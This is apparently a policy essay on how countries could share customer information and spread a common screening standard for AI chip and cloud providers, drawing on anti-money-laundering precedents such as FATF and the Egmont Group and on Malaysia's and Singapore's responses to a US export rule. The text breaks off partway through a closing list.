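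A statute has the widest reach because it can cover providers that neither sell to the government nor need new chips. If several countries name the same standard in their laws, a provider that works in all of them can use one set of procedures. Faveri and colleagues add that a shared legal standard makes it harder for international companies to choose the most convenient regulator.

Lawmakers have to decide which version of the standard to name in the law. A law that names a particular edition may soon be out of date. If it names whatever edition is current, the groups that write the standard can change companies' legal duties without a vote in parliament, which would be hard to accept if those groups were five cloud companies. It would be safer to let the industry group propose changes and require a regulator to approve each one before it takes effect.

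## Sharing customer information across borders

Orrin Systems, the hypothetical company that failed an American server maker's checks, might get its chips even if every provider followed the same screening rule. Suppose a provider in Singapore discovers Orrin's military links and turns it away. A month later, Orrin applies to a provider in Frankfurt, which asks the same questions. Orrin now knows which of its answers failed, and it has had time to find a new director and set up a new holding company. Unless the Singapore provider tells someone about the refusal, the Frankfurt provider will have to screen Orrin without knowing about it.

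A divided order is harder to spot. Orrin might rent 4 million, 5 million and 6 million TPP from three providers and exceed the American limit of 12 million unnoticed. A provider can pass on a refusal in one message about one customer, but to find a divided order, somebody has to compare what all the providers know about their large customers, most of whom have done nothing wrong.

### From a bank's report to a foreign government

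Governments already have a system for sharing information of this kind about bank customers. Each country's financial intelligence unit receives reports from its banks, and 182 of these units belong to the Egmont Group, an association that began in 1995 and runs a secure network for exchanging messages. Larkfield, the invented coffee importer that told its bank to expect $200,000 a month and then received $3 million, shows how the system works:

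1. The bank asks Larkfield about the money, gets no good answer and sends a report to the unit in its own country. In the United States this is the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury, and a bank normally has 30 days to report.
2. The unit compares the report with its other records. Two more banks may have reported the same director for other reasons. Larkfield's bank could not have known this, because banks do not normally see one another's reports.
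3. If the money is about to leave, the unit may be able to stop it. Of the 139 units that answered a 2025 survey, 97 could postpone or suspend a transaction, according to the Egmont Group's *Annual Report 2024–2025* (2026).
4. The $3 million came from Portugal, so the unit sends a request to its Portuguese counterpart over the secure network. The Portuguese unit could also have written first, if it had noticed the payment. Units call this a spontaneous disclosure.
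5. The Portuguese unit searches its records and replies. The unit that asked needs permission before it gives the answer to anyone else, and prosecutors who want evidence for a trial usually have to make a separate, formal request.

Under the Egmont Group's *EG Principles for Information Exchange* (2025), financial intelligence units should be able to exchange information fast enough to stop a payment. Fast exchange can work well. According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), victims and their banks reported $362.6 million in stolen money to FinCEN's rapid response programme that fiscal year, and the programme's partners froze about half of it. A compute provider could cut off a rental at least as quickly as a payment can be stopped.

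The units also have to trust one another to keep information confidential. In 2024 Colombia's president, Gustavo Petro, went on television and described a confidential report about a cash payment for Israeli spyware. The Egmont Group then suspended the Colombian unit's access to the network because of the unauthorised disclosure, according to AMLP Forum's *Egmont Group issues statement on FIU Colombia*.

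Unlike FATF, the Egmont Group includes Taiwan but not mainland China.

### How many reports anyone uses

| | Egmont members, 2024 | United States, fiscal year 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious-transaction reports received | 22.6 million | 4.8 million |
| Requests sent to foreign units | 22,625 | 539 |
| Spontaneous disclosures sent abroad | 106,736 | 359 |

Egmont members sent about one request abroad for every thousand reports they received. The share of reports that led to a request is probably small too, but this ratio doesn't measure it exactly because a single request can cover more than 50 people or companies.

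Nobody has a good figure for how many suspicious-transaction reports investigators use. In 2020, sources told BuzzFeed News that most American reports are never read. In the 2025 fiscal year, FinCEN's database already held a report on the main suspect in 88.6% of the cases opened by criminal investigators at the US tax agency, but only 11.7% of cases began with such a report. So the reports seem to be most useful to investigators who already have a name to search for.

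The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has a firmer figure for the reports that banks must file on cash transactions above $10,000 in a day. Its *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) found that law enforcement agencies used FinCEN's search portal to open only about 5.4% of the reports filed between 2014 and 2023. This is still a rough measure of use, because officials can download thousands of reports without reading them, or read a summary without opening the report. Raising the threshold to $20,000 would have cut the number of reports in 2023 by 65%.

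An office that received reports on computing should ask for few of them and make them easy to search. Reporting an activity does not by itself stop it. BuzzFeed News noted that banks can report a suspicious payment and then process it anyway. A compute provider could likewise report a training run and let it finish.

American banks may also share suspicions directly with one another under section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act. More than 7,200 financial institutions have registered to do so, but only about 65,000 (1.4%) of the 4.8 million reports of suspicious activity in 2025 mentioned it. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) suggests a similar platform for cloud companies. The 2024 US proposal on foreign cloud customers would have let American providers share threat information, which might have included a list of high-risk customers, according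 to the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin. The banks' experience suggests that permission alone might not lead to much sharing.

### Lists of names and lists of goods

Governments that control exports mostly share information by publishing lists. Avellar and Grunewald propose that exporters check customers against the Entity List, the Treasury's sanctions lists and three others, including the Unverified List, which names companies that US officials could not properly check. Other countries keep their own lists and sometimes copy American entries, as Taiwan did with Huawei and SMIC in 2025.

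Being listed does the most harm to a company that is too big to change its name. Huawei's revenue fell by 29% in 2021, after the United States put it on the Entity List and then cut off its supply of chips made abroad with American technology. A small trading company can close and reopen under another name. In June 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security tried to deal with this by listing eight addresses in Hong Kong that many shell companies had used.

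The Common High Priority List, which the United States, the EU, the UK and Japan drew up for their export controls on Russia, lists goods instead of companies. It has 50 customs codes, based partly on components that Ukrainians found in Russian weapons. A customs officer in Georgia or a bank in Dubai can use it without knowing about electronics. American officials also asked banks to look for payments that suggested evasion of the controls, and banks filed 333 reports of such payments between June 2022 and July 2023, covering nearly $1 billion.

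Researchers at the Kyiv School of Economics estimated that Russia imported only about 10% less of these goods in the first ten months of 2023 than before the sanctions. The list helped officials see where the goods were going, but it didn't help them stop traders in countries outside the coalition against Russia from supplying them.

A similar list for AI would need more detail. One customs code for processors covers both washing machine controllers and advanced AI chips, so governments would have to name chip models or specify a total processing performance (TPP). Like any customs measure, the list would also miss chips rented through the cloud.

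### Who would see the records

Governments could share information about computing in at least three ways. Each provider could report to its own government, governments could keep a common registry, or providers could compare encrypted records.

| Design | What the provider's government sees | What other governments see | What other providers see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports to the provider's own government | Names, owners and usage of large or suspicious customers | Whatever the first government sends them | Nothing |
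| Shared registry | Its own entries and any others it may search | Entries they may search | Nothing, or a yes-or-no answer |
| Matching of encrypted records | Matches that providers must report | Matches that the first government passes on | Customers they have in common, or only those above a limit |

### Reports to the provider's own government

Under this design, which is modeled on bank reporting, a provider in Japan would report to an office in Tokyo, which would decide what to send abroad. Allison and Triolo (2024), in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, suggest a version in which AI developers report large training runs to their own governments, which then share selected information under agreed criteria. American cloud companies would confirm that the developers had reported, but would not routinely send the details to the US government.

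The weakness is that each government has to know what the others need. If Orrin's three providers are in Japan, Germany and Brazil, each government has one ordinary-looking record and no reason to ask about it. A government that wants to attract data centres may also prefer not to draw attention to their customers. To find divided orders, governments would have to send each other some records automatically, such as the name and total of every customer above 3 million TPP (about 190 H200s).

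The reports would also have to arrive in time. Avellar and Grunewald propose that cloud providers report each customer's total computation twice a year, to the Bureau of Industry and Security or to accredited auditors. But a very large customer might finish a training run months before the report was due. Providers should report very large contracts when the customer signs them.

### A shared registry of chips or customers

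A chip registry would record each chip's serial number, owner and perhaps location. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) calls for a worldwide registry that records each chip's successive holders, as part of a system that would let governments halt dangerous training runs. The world has roughly 17 million H100-equivalents, and financial intelligence units receive more reports than that every year, so the number of entries would be manageable.

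Avellar and Grunewald propose a chip registry run by the Bureau of Industry and Security. Its main benefit would be exposing contradictions, such as two data centres reporting the same serial number. The bureau's current records show what companies have exported, but generally not which chips are in a building now. The bureau does require some pre-approved data centres to keep inventory logs and report every six months. Avellar and Grunewald concede that recording resales between foreign countries would require cooperation from resellers and governments, which may not be available everywhere.

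A chip registry shows who owns a chip but not who is renting it. A registry of large customers would add that information, but it would be much more sensitive because it would show how much computing power each AI developer had and where. Spies and competitors would want it. The operator could reduce the risk by letting providers ask only whether a particular customer was above a limit, and by recording every search.

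Registries can also fall into disuse. The US register of company owners opened in early 2024, and FinCEN first gave access to six federal law enforcement agencies. GAO reports that their searches fell sharply in October 2024 and generally stayed low until March 2026. FinCEN blamed lawsuits, changes to the programme and the March 2025 exemption for American companies, which covered about 99% of the entities that had been required to report.

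### Matching encrypted records

Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could share information about training runs split across providers while protecting customers' privacy. One suitable technique is private set intersection, which lets two companies find the customers they have in common without showing each other the rest.

Scrambling each customer's registration number with a public formula and comparing the results is not safe, because a competitor could scramble every number in the company register and see which ones matched. Private set intersection prevents this by adding a secret number on each side.

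Suppose a public formula turns Orrin's registration number into 4. Provider A's secret number is 3 and provider B's is 5. They agree to do all arithmetic modulo 23, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 23.

- A calculates 4³ = 64, which leaves 18, and sends 18 to B. B raises it to the power of 5 and gets 3.
- B calculates 4⁵ = 1,024, which leaves 12, and sends 12 to A. A raises it to the power of 3 and also gets 3.

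The results agree because (4³)⁵ and (4⁵)³ are the same number. Two different customers would give different results. In practice the numbers are hundreds of digits long, so neither provider can work out the other's secret or the names of customers who did not match.

A match alone proves little, since many honest customers use several clouds. The providers also need to know how much computing power the customer rents in total, which they can calculate without revealing their separate figures. The provider that rents Orrin 4 million TPP splits this figure into three random pieces that add up to it, such as 9 million, −7 million and 2 million. It keeps one piece and sends one to each of the other two providers, which split their own figures of 5 million and 6 million the same way. Each provider then adds up the three pieces it holds and announces the result, and the three results add up to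 15 million. This needs at least three providers, because with only two, each could subtract its own figure from the total to find the other's. More elaborate methods reveal only whether the total is above 12 million.

For years, financial intelligence units in the EU have used a matching tool called Ma3tch to check whether another unit has records on the same person. The Egmont Group is developing a matching system for its own network.

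Encryption does not help if the records are wrong. If Orrin rents through three subsidiaries with three registration numbers, the records will not match, so providers have to trace the ultimate parent first and agree on how to identify it. A dishonest provider could also enter names that are not its customers to find out whom its competitors serve. An auditor could deter this by checking a sample of entries against real contracts. Somebody must also have a duty to act on a match, or the providers will learn that Orrin is over the limit and keep renting to it.

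Small providers may not have the engineers to run such a system. The 2024 US proposal partly addressed this, according to Gilbert + Tobin. Officials would have looked favourably on a provider's request for exemption from the standard identity checks if the provider belonged to a consortium that developed privacy-preserving ways to share data and offered its tools to smaller companies.

Refusals are probably the best information to share first, because they are few and do not involve the records of every large customer. Providers would already record them under the scheme Egan and Heim proposed. But sharing refusals also spreads mistakes. If the Singapore provider mistook an honest company with a similar name for Orrin, every other provider could refuse that company too. A shared refusal should therefore give the reason and an expiry date, and the customer should be able to challenge it.

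### European privacy law and American access

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation protects information about people, so it covers the names, birth dates and addresses of a company's owners but mostly not the number of chips the company rents. A company may process such personal data to meet a legal obligation, but only if the obligation comes from EU or member-state law, so an American rule is not enough. EU courts have twice struck down arrangements for sending personal data to the United States. In September 2025 a lower EU court upheld the latest arrangement, and the challenger appealed.

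The best response is to require providers, under European law, to report to a European authority. Anti-money-laundering law is already moving this way. According to AML Intelligence, the EU's data protection watchdog and new anti-money-laundering authority have set up a group to write guidance on what members of information-sharing partnerships may share.

Many foreign customers worry more about what the US government would do with the information. Allison and Triolo cite the CLOUD Act of 2018, which makes it easier for American courts to get data that US companies store abroad, and lasting anger in Europe over the surveillance that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. The concern has some basis, since Heim and colleagues note that the US government used its foreign intelligence powers in 2022 to demand access to more than 42,000 Microsoft accounts. They add that Chinese law requires companies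 to help with intelligence work when asked, so customers have reason to distrust a Chinese-run system too.

Heim and colleagues suggest that providers report to the allied country where the customer is based, provided that its government shares some information with Washington. A European customer's details would then go first to a government that the customer can vote out or take to court. A 2010 agreement on bank data offers a precedent. The US Treasury had been secretly using records from SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries messages between banks. Under the agreement, the Treasury must send its requests to the EU's police agency, Europol, which checks them before SWIFT hands over any data. A similar check could work for data about computing customers, although it would slow down urgent requests.

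Sharing customer information could also expose trade secrets. The 2024 US proposal would have required providers to report how much computing power a foreign customer's training run was expected to use, when it would start and finish, and details of the model and the customer's security. Competitors could learn a great deal from this information. Allison and Triolo describe a warning from French AI experts that the American plans threatened privacy and trade secrets and could "reinforce American dominance". Governments can address much of this concern by collecting less. To detect an order that a customer has split up, they need to know who the customer is and roughly how much computing power it rents, but nothing about its model.

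### Laws against obeying foreign restrictions

Some governments forbid companies to comply with certain foreign restrictions. The EU's Blocking Statute of 1996 bars European companies from complying with a list of foreign laws, mainly US sanctions on Cuba and Iran, without the European Commission's permission, and anyone harmed can sue. In 2021 the EU's highest court ruled that a company that cuts off a customer may have to prove that its reason was not compliance with a listed law. American chip controls are not on the list, so a European provider can follow them for now. But the EU could add them if it came to see them as an attack on its own companies.

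China's laws are a more immediate problem. Under the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021, Chinese companies can sue anyone who carries out discriminatory foreign measures against them. In May 2025 China's commerce ministry warned that companies that helped enforce American restrictions on Huawei's Ascend AI chips might be breaking that law. A provider could face the same accusation if it refuses Orrin for having a Chinese parent company, or shares Orrin's name so that others will refuse it.

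Providers can reduce the risk by asking every customer the same questions and reporting the answers only to their own government, which then decides whom they must refuse. This strengthens their defence, but a Chinese court does not have to accept it. Providers with no staff, property or sales in China can largely ignore the risk, but most large American cloud and chip companies cannot, and may try to share as little as the law allows.

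China's Data Security Law also forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. If a criminal group rented chips in both Virginia and Shanghai, the Shanghai provider could not legally answer an American request for the customer's name without that approval. The request would have to go through a Chinese government office, so even a narrow agreement on terrorists and criminals would need to name the office and set a deadline for its reply.

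## Getting other countries to adopt and enforce the rule

A customer refused by one provider will look for another in the country with the weakest screening. That country's participation matters most to a screening standard, but it has the least reason to join, because its data centres would have to pay for the checks and would lose the customers who came to avoid them.

### Copying the rule or undercutting it

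In *The International Politics of Harmonization*, Simmons (2001) studied a similar problem in finance, asking why some rules spread easily from New York and London while others needed years of political pressure. She assumed that the leading financial centre would keep its own rule whatever others did, because its market was so large. In her account, the outcome then depended on whether firms elsewhere would earn more by copying the rule or by undercutting it, and on how much undercutting would hurt the leading centre.

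| | Undercutting hurts the leader | Undercutting hardly hurts the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Others gain by copying | Bank capital rules. Markets spread the rule, and an international body gives technical help | Accounting rules for companies that sell shares. Companies adopt them without much help |
| Others gain by undercutting | Money-laundering rules. The leader applies pressure, usually through a body that monitors and punishes | The leader has little reason to act, and the rule rarely spreads |

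Bank capital is the money that a bank's owners stand to lose before its depositors do. In the 1980s the United States and Britain agreed on how to measure it and how much banks should hold, and central bankers from the Group of Ten rich countries adopted common guidelines in December 1987. Most other countries followed without being forced, because banks lend to one another and a bank from a country without the rule looked like a worse risk. By 1994, all 129 countries in one survey had some capital requirement, and 92% reportedly used a method like the Group of Ten's.

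Money-laundering rules made it harder for the countries that adopted them to compete for business. Bankers in Liechtenstein said that even mild checks on customers threatened the country's competitiveness. Each country that gave in to pressure to adopt the rules also made bank secrecy scarcer, so the remaining havens could charge more for it.

The United States first applied pressure alone. A 1988 law required the Treasury to negotiate with foreign governments so that their banks would record cash deposits above $10,000. The president could bar banks that refused from the American payment clearing system. Simmons reports that the law achieved little, partly because officials feared that other countries would retaliate or build their own clearing systems. The United States and its allies then set up FATF and applied pressure together.

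Rules on renting out chips are more like money laundering rules than bank capital rules. A provider can profit from serving a customer it should refuse. Suppose a Malaysian provider can rent 4,000 chips to an ordinary customer for $2.50 an hour each, and an invented company, Orrin Systems, offers $3.50. Accepting would bring in an extra $35 million a year. If US officials found out, they would stop the provider from buying its next generation of chips, which would have earned it $240 million in profit. On these made-up figures, the deal is worth it financially if the chance of getting caught is below about 15%. A provider that does not plan to expand has much less to lose, so it might accept even if it expected to be caught.

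Access to the leading country's market can give other countries a reason to conform. In finance this meant access to American investors, and for data centres it means access to Nvidia's next chips. If the United States sells new chips only to cloud providers that screen their customers, copying the rule becomes the better business decision for countries that host data centres, as long as they want American chips and expect cheating to be caught.

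Adoption also depends on what the rule is meant to do. A provider that turns away fraudsters and terrorists loses little revenue and improves its reputation, so identity checks could spread the way bank capital rules did. But Chinese companies are often large customers who pay their bills, and most host countries allow providers to serve them. Few host countries will require providers to screen customers by their ultimate parent company unless someone rewards or pressures them.

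### How FATF's lists changed national laws

In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, Morse (2019) argued that FATF's public lists put pressure on governments through banks. When FATF lists a country, international banks move money elsewhere, and its government changes its laws to get the money back.

She compared listed and unlisted countries in a talk for the UCLA Burkle Center. About 20 countries had strong laws against terrorist financing in 2009, the year before FATF began its present system of lists, and more than 100 had them six years later. None of the countries that FATF went on to list had such a law in 2009, compared with about 20% of those it never listed. Once listed, a country had an almost 100% probability of adopting a strong law within 60 months, compared with around 25% for an unlisted country. Overall, listed countries were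 eight times more likely to adopt one.

FATF listed these countries because their rules were weak, and it told them what they had to fix to get off the list. The comparison is therefore good evidence that a public list with clear conditions for removal gets countries to pass laws, but it does not show that they enforced those laws.

Morse also describes how the pressure reached politicians, many of whom had never heard of FATF. Often the country's banking association warned them. In the Philippines, companies that transfer migrant workers' wages pushed for reform because listing made their business more expensive. The countries that depended most on cross-border banking changed their laws fastest. A chip standard would similarly need a local industry that loses money when its government does nothing.

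### How much money a listed country loses

Estimates of the financial damage from grey-listing vary widely. In the largest well-known estimate, published in 2021 for the International Monetary Fund, Kida and Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by about 7.6% of GDP on average. They studied 89 emerging and developing economies from 2000 to 2017 and used machine learning to choose which economic conditions to control for.

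Payment records suggest a smaller effect. In SWIFT's data on messages between banks, the number of payments a country received from abroad fell by up to 10% after grey-listing, while the number it sent did not change.

Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021), in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, questioned whether markets punish listed countries at all. Morse had found that listing was associated with a fall of about 14% in cross-border bank lending, but so much economic data was missing that this estimate rested on only ten countries. When Case-Ruchala and Nance used a sample of all 47 listed countries and 88 that FATF never listed, the fall was between 2% and 3%, which is too small to distinguish from chance. The larger sample leaves out the control variables, but removing them from the smaller one made little difference. They also tested listings up to 2020 and found no significant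 effect on bank lending, portfolio investment, foreign direct investment or World Bank aid.

Listing could still be harmful. In the further test, the plausible effects on bank lending ranged from a fall of about a third to a rise of about a quarter, so it could not rule out Morse's 14% either. The way banks screen customers is more persuasive evidence against a large effect. They check customers against dozens or even hundreds of lists and buy detailed data on individual clients, so one more fact about a client's country may not change their decision. One version of the Wolfsberg Group's questionnaire for checking other banks has 107 questions, and none mentions FATF's lists.

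The effect may also have changed over time. *Economic impact of FATF Greylisting* (2024) found significant negative correlations with several economic measures, particularly between 2008 and 2015, but some positive ones later. From February 2016, FATF added to the grey list only countries that had committed to a plan and timetable, so investors may have started to see listing partly as a sign of reform.

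Listing probably costs some countries a lot and others very little, and the figure of 7.6% of GDP does not reliably predict any one country's loss. Many governments changed their laws anyway, apparently because they feared the damage. A new list of countries with weak computing checks might not frighten governments as much, so it would need a penalty that they knew about in advance.

### Adopting a rule for the sake of reputation

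Some governments copy rules mainly to look respectable. In a 2008 article that drew on interviews with officials from Barbados, Mauritius and Vanuatu, the political scientist J. C. Sharman argued that developing countries adopted standard anti-money-laundering policies without much evidence that they worked. Some were responding to direct threats. Others wanted to appear modern and trustworthy, or feared that investors would prefer a competitor that had already adopted the rules.

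Reputation and coercion are hard to separate in Sharman's account. One official told him that the prospect of blacklisting concentrated policymakers' minds like "a gun to the head". Policymakers feared a bad reputation because larger countries had decided what counted as one.

*Regulatory interdependence in global finance* (2020) finds similar motives in banking regulation in poorer countries. Large banks and regulators there want to impress foreign investors and other regulators, politicians seek foreign capital, and ideas arrive from international policy circles.

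A screening standard could use these motives, especially among countries that compete to be the region's safest place for a data centre. But a government may pass the law and then fail to enforce it, because passing it earns much of the reputation and enforcement accounts for most of the cost.

### The levers on countries that host data centres

Governments that want others to adopt a chip rule can do more than publish a list, because they can withhold the chips.

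Export licences are the most direct tool. The United States now requires them for most advanced chips going to five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, and it can attach screening conditions to each licence. Those conditions bind the buyer but leave the host country's law unchanged. To get that country to change its law, Washington would have to offer its government something, such as a licensing exemption for countries that adopt and enforce the standard. It gave a similar exemption in 2024 to countries that matched its controls on quantum computers.

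Larger quotas can also be used to reward governments that cooperate. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have limited most countries to 790 million TPP of chips up to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. A government that signed a security agreement with the United States could have doubled its quota. The terms were clear, but the limit was unpopular because it covered friendly countries that had done nothing wrong.

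An investment deal can require far more of a company than a general rule could, but it binds only the company that receives the money. When Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, for example, the Emirati company agreed to remove Huawei equipment from its systems.

Trade agreements can bind a whole country. In October 2025 Malaysia signed one with the United States and promised to align with American export controls and keep its companies from undermining them. The United States kept its tariff on most Malaysian goods at 19% and exempted some products. The next month, China told Malaysia that it had serious concerns about parts of the agreement.

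On paper, this commitment is much broader than a duty to screen customers, because it would cover American controls that Malaysia had no part in writing. But it relied on the threat of tariffs, and in February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law President Trump had used for his tariffs did not authorise them. A country that adopts a rule to avoid a tariff has less reason to enforce it once the tariff is gone. It is also unclear whether the agreement ever took effect.

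The November 2026 rule adds threats against countries that "tolerate evasion". The Bureau of Industry and Security lists the consequences that the Commerce Department will consider:

- restrictions on imports from the country
- new licence requirements for advanced chips
- a lower status for the country in the US export control system
- Entity List designations and temporary export bans for the foreign companies and people involved

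The last of these penalizes the people responsible, while import restrictions could hurt a Malaysian furniture maker that has never bought a server. That would be unfair, but it might be effective because it would give other industries a reason to demand enforcement, as the money transfer companies did in the Philippines.

Washington may not carry out the harsher threats. By a common estimate, Malaysia does about 13% of the world's chip testing and packaging, so broad import restrictions could disrupt American supply chains. The rule's summary also does not define toleration, so a government that wants to avoid the American penalties has to guess how many inspections or prosecutions would be enough. By contrast, a country on FATF's grey list has an action plan that tells it what it must do to leave.

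### How Malaysia responded

Malaysia has a lot to lose. Data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2% of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, or RM123.5 billion, according to *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026). The United States was the largest foreign investor, with about RM60 billion, while China and Singapore each invested around RM38 billion.

The government's position changed quickly in November. The dispute centred on Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that US officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

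On 12 November the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said he had no plans to investigate Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian unit. If the company had bought chips for its own data centres, he could not see which law would apply, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). Malaysian law controls chips that leave the country but not who uses them inside it. The minister also said the government was considering a law to monitor data centres. Applicants would have to disclose who would operate a new centre, where it would be and how many AI chips it would bring in.

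The United States announced its new rule on 16 November. Two days later, Johari said that data centres should comply, and Malaysia was already investigating Megaspeed's local unit, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). He also said that Malaysia had received no evidence of illegal re-exports and would need to see shipping documents before accusing anyone. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) adds that he asked the United States to explain the licensing requirements and how the rule treats services to third parties. The government planned to notify all 117 approved data-centre projects once it had the official details.

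On 24 November the United States put Megaspeed and six related entities on its trade blacklist. Mustaffa reports that, in response, Malaysia's trade ministry had the country's investment agency tell data-centre operators not to host these entities, lease them space or provide them services. About two weeks before this instruction, Malaysia had seen no law it could apply.

American pressure led Malaysia to act, as it had in 2025, when the country introduced its export permit for AI chips. But Malaysia acted only against customers the United States had named. The instruction does not require operators to find out who owns their other customers, so it would miss a company like Megaspeed that the United States had not yet identified. The proposed monitoring law could help if it covered customers who rent chips, but the details Johari gave concern only operators and chips.

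Investors also reacted. The Malaysian data-centre stock MN Holdings fell by as much as 19.35% during trading on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026). A property consultant told Mustaffa that projects might struggle to get funding if they depended heavily on Chinese customers or had no clear way to comply with the US rules. An unnamed industry source in Shanghai thought up to half of the signed future capacity in South-East Asia might never be built. These are early reactions, and the last is one person's guess.

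The shares fell because of American law, so their fall is not evidence that investors would punish poor screening on their own. But lenders could reinforce the law. A bank that finances a data centre needs to know that the operator will still be able to buy chips in three years, so it could make proof of customer screening a condition of the loan.

### How Singapore and its neighbours responded

Singapore's government first responded on 16 November by saying that it took its reputation seriously and did not condone companies using their association with Singapore to circumvent other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*). This suggests that Singapore would adopt a standard partly for the reasons Sharman describes. But it has not made such evasion a crime, which would be a stronger step than refusing to condone it.

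The digital minister, Josephine Teo, said the next day that Singapore wanted legitimate businesses to keep their "trusted access" to AI infrastructure. *S'pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking 'trusted access' for legitimate businesses* (Ng, 2026) also reports a complaint from the home affairs ministry that the US Justice Department and the FBI had done little to help Singapore's investigations despite repeated requests, especially in a case involving the American server maker Super Micro. If the complaint is right, the US was about to restrict chip sales to Singapore because of diversion while being slow to help Singapore investigate it.

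Teo also spoke of letting a "coalition of the willing" lead on AI risks, and mentioned a joint proposal by Singapore, Norway and Finland on matters such as reporting safety incidents. The proposal shows that Singapore is willing to help write rules, though it was not about customer screening.

Thailand's vice-minister for commerce said the country did not want to be a hub for sending American chips on to China and would examine data centres more closely. Indonesia was reviewing the rule. Earlier in 2026, its officials had raided a Megaspeed subsidiary for an inquiry the FBI had requested, and found server racks without the expected AI chips. None of these governments openly defended evasion, so a shared rule may have more support than one would expect from the arguments over the American one.

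### Countries that must comply but cannot vote

FATF's critics object that a few rich governments write rules for everyone else. Al Jarani argues that high-income countries have imposed a failed model of fighting terrorist financing on developing countries, which can't spare the resources for it but can't risk being blacklisted. In her talk, Morse gave the example of Fiji, a small country with little financial crime that might reasonably ask why it needs the full set of laws.

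Evidence suggests that the burden is uneven. *No Country for Dirty Money?* (Fracassi, Lee and Roukny, 2025) found that a country's wealth and size were the main factors behind its level of compliance, probably because the system has high fixed costs. Some countries also suffer when banks overreact. According to Morse, no international bank would serve Vanuatu or Nauru for a time.

A computing standard can avoid much of this. Countries with few advanced chips, such as Fiji, could be exempt until they host more. The countries that host many are few enough that all of them could have seats on the standard-setting body from the start. Richer members could also pay for training and for a shared service that checks who owns a company. If host countries have no say in the standard, they may still adopt it under pressure, but their officials will have little interest in making it work.

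### Politics in the choice of countries

Another objection is that powerful countries escape listing. Insight Threat Intelligence's *Greylisted and Red Flags* counts 87 countries that have been on FATF's list at some time. Of the places listed at the time of writing, it classes only three as part of the Global North: Bulgaria, Monaco and the British Virgin Islands. Poorer countries often do have weaker supervision, so this pattern doesn't prove bias. But Morse notes that Germany, which FATF did not list, was much slower to adopt a comprehensive law on terrorist financing than some listed countries.

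Published criteria make favouritism harder to hide. Anyone can see, for example, that FATF gave the United States a bad rating on company ownership but never listed the country. The American choice of five countries for chip licences is harder to check, because the Bureau of Industry and Security's summary of the rule refers to an unacceptable risk of diversion but gives no comparative scores. A shared standard could require the same tests for every host above a certain amount of computing power, and require the results to be published before any government decided on penalties.

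### One country's pressure and a shared standard

American pressure may get quick results, but it differs from a common rule because the United States can change its demands without other countries' agreement and does not apply all of them to its own companies.

Supporters of pressure can reply that most standards begin this way. Simmons concludes that the dominant financial centres mostly imposed the financial harmonisation of the 1980s and 1990s, with little mutual adjustment. Waiting for every host to agree could take years, and Orrin would keep renting chips in the meantime.

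This is a good argument for starting with pressure, but the same history also shows the limits of pressure. The 1988 banking law failed as a unilateral threat, and FATF did better after its members agreed to have their own countries assessed. In a fair exchange for chips, host countries would screen customers. The United States would follow the same rule at home, answer requests from host countries' investigators, and make licences easier to get for countries that pass an assessment.

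### The Chinese alternative

The strongest practical objection is that strict conditions will send customers and host countries to Chinese suppliers. American officials had a similar worry about foreign clearing systems in 1988. The size of the risk today depends on how many chips China can spare.

Estimates suggest that Huawei can spare few AI chips for export. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year and that most would stay in China. In September, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading 910C chips in 2026. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated in December 2025 that Huawei's output of AI computing power would be about 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 and 4% in 2026. These were forecasts, and both American officials and their critics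 had reasons to choose assumptions that supported their positions.

If Huawei sent Malaysia all the 910C chips it plans to make in 2026, they would fill less than 4% of the capacity of the country's approved data centres. This rough calculation uses the higher production figure of 600,000 chips. Each chip in a large Huawei system uses about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the other equipment, so together they would use about 900 megawatts. Malaysia's 117 approved data centres could use up to 23,500 megawatts. Many of those centres are unfinished and some will do ordinary computing, but the gap is still very large.

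The choice has already proved sensitive in Malaysia. In May 2025 a deputy minister announced that the country would deploy 3,000 Huawei Ascend chips by 2026, and her office withdrew the statement a day later. That was a tiny number compared with what Malaysian data centres were buying from Nvidia.

Chinese cloud companies are a more immediate alternative for some customers. Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei all run data centres in South-East Asia. They cannot freely install new Nvidia chips there, because American rules depend on where a company is headquartered, so they could replace few of the rentals that a large AI developer would lose. But a customer that wants to run a finished model, or train a small one, may need only a few hundred chips. Unless Chinese providers also screened their customers, criminals and terrorists could therefore rent from them, despite China's small chip output.

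The United States has strong leverage over host countries while they have no good substitute for Nvidia chips, but that leverage will weaken as Chinese production grows. This is a reason to use it now to get screening laws and inspectors in place, since these could remain after the countries stop depending on Nvidia. Using it mainly to punish host countries would give them more reason to buy from China as soon as they can.

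### When adoption spreads, stalls or stays on paper

Adoption is likely to spread if:

- a country that adopts the rule gets something valuable, such as chips without individual licences, and the supplier keeps its promise
- competing hosts adopt it at about the same time, so that none gains customers by waiting
- local companies lose money when their government falls behind, and know which law would solve the problem
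- the countries that promote the rule apply it at home

It is likely to stall if:

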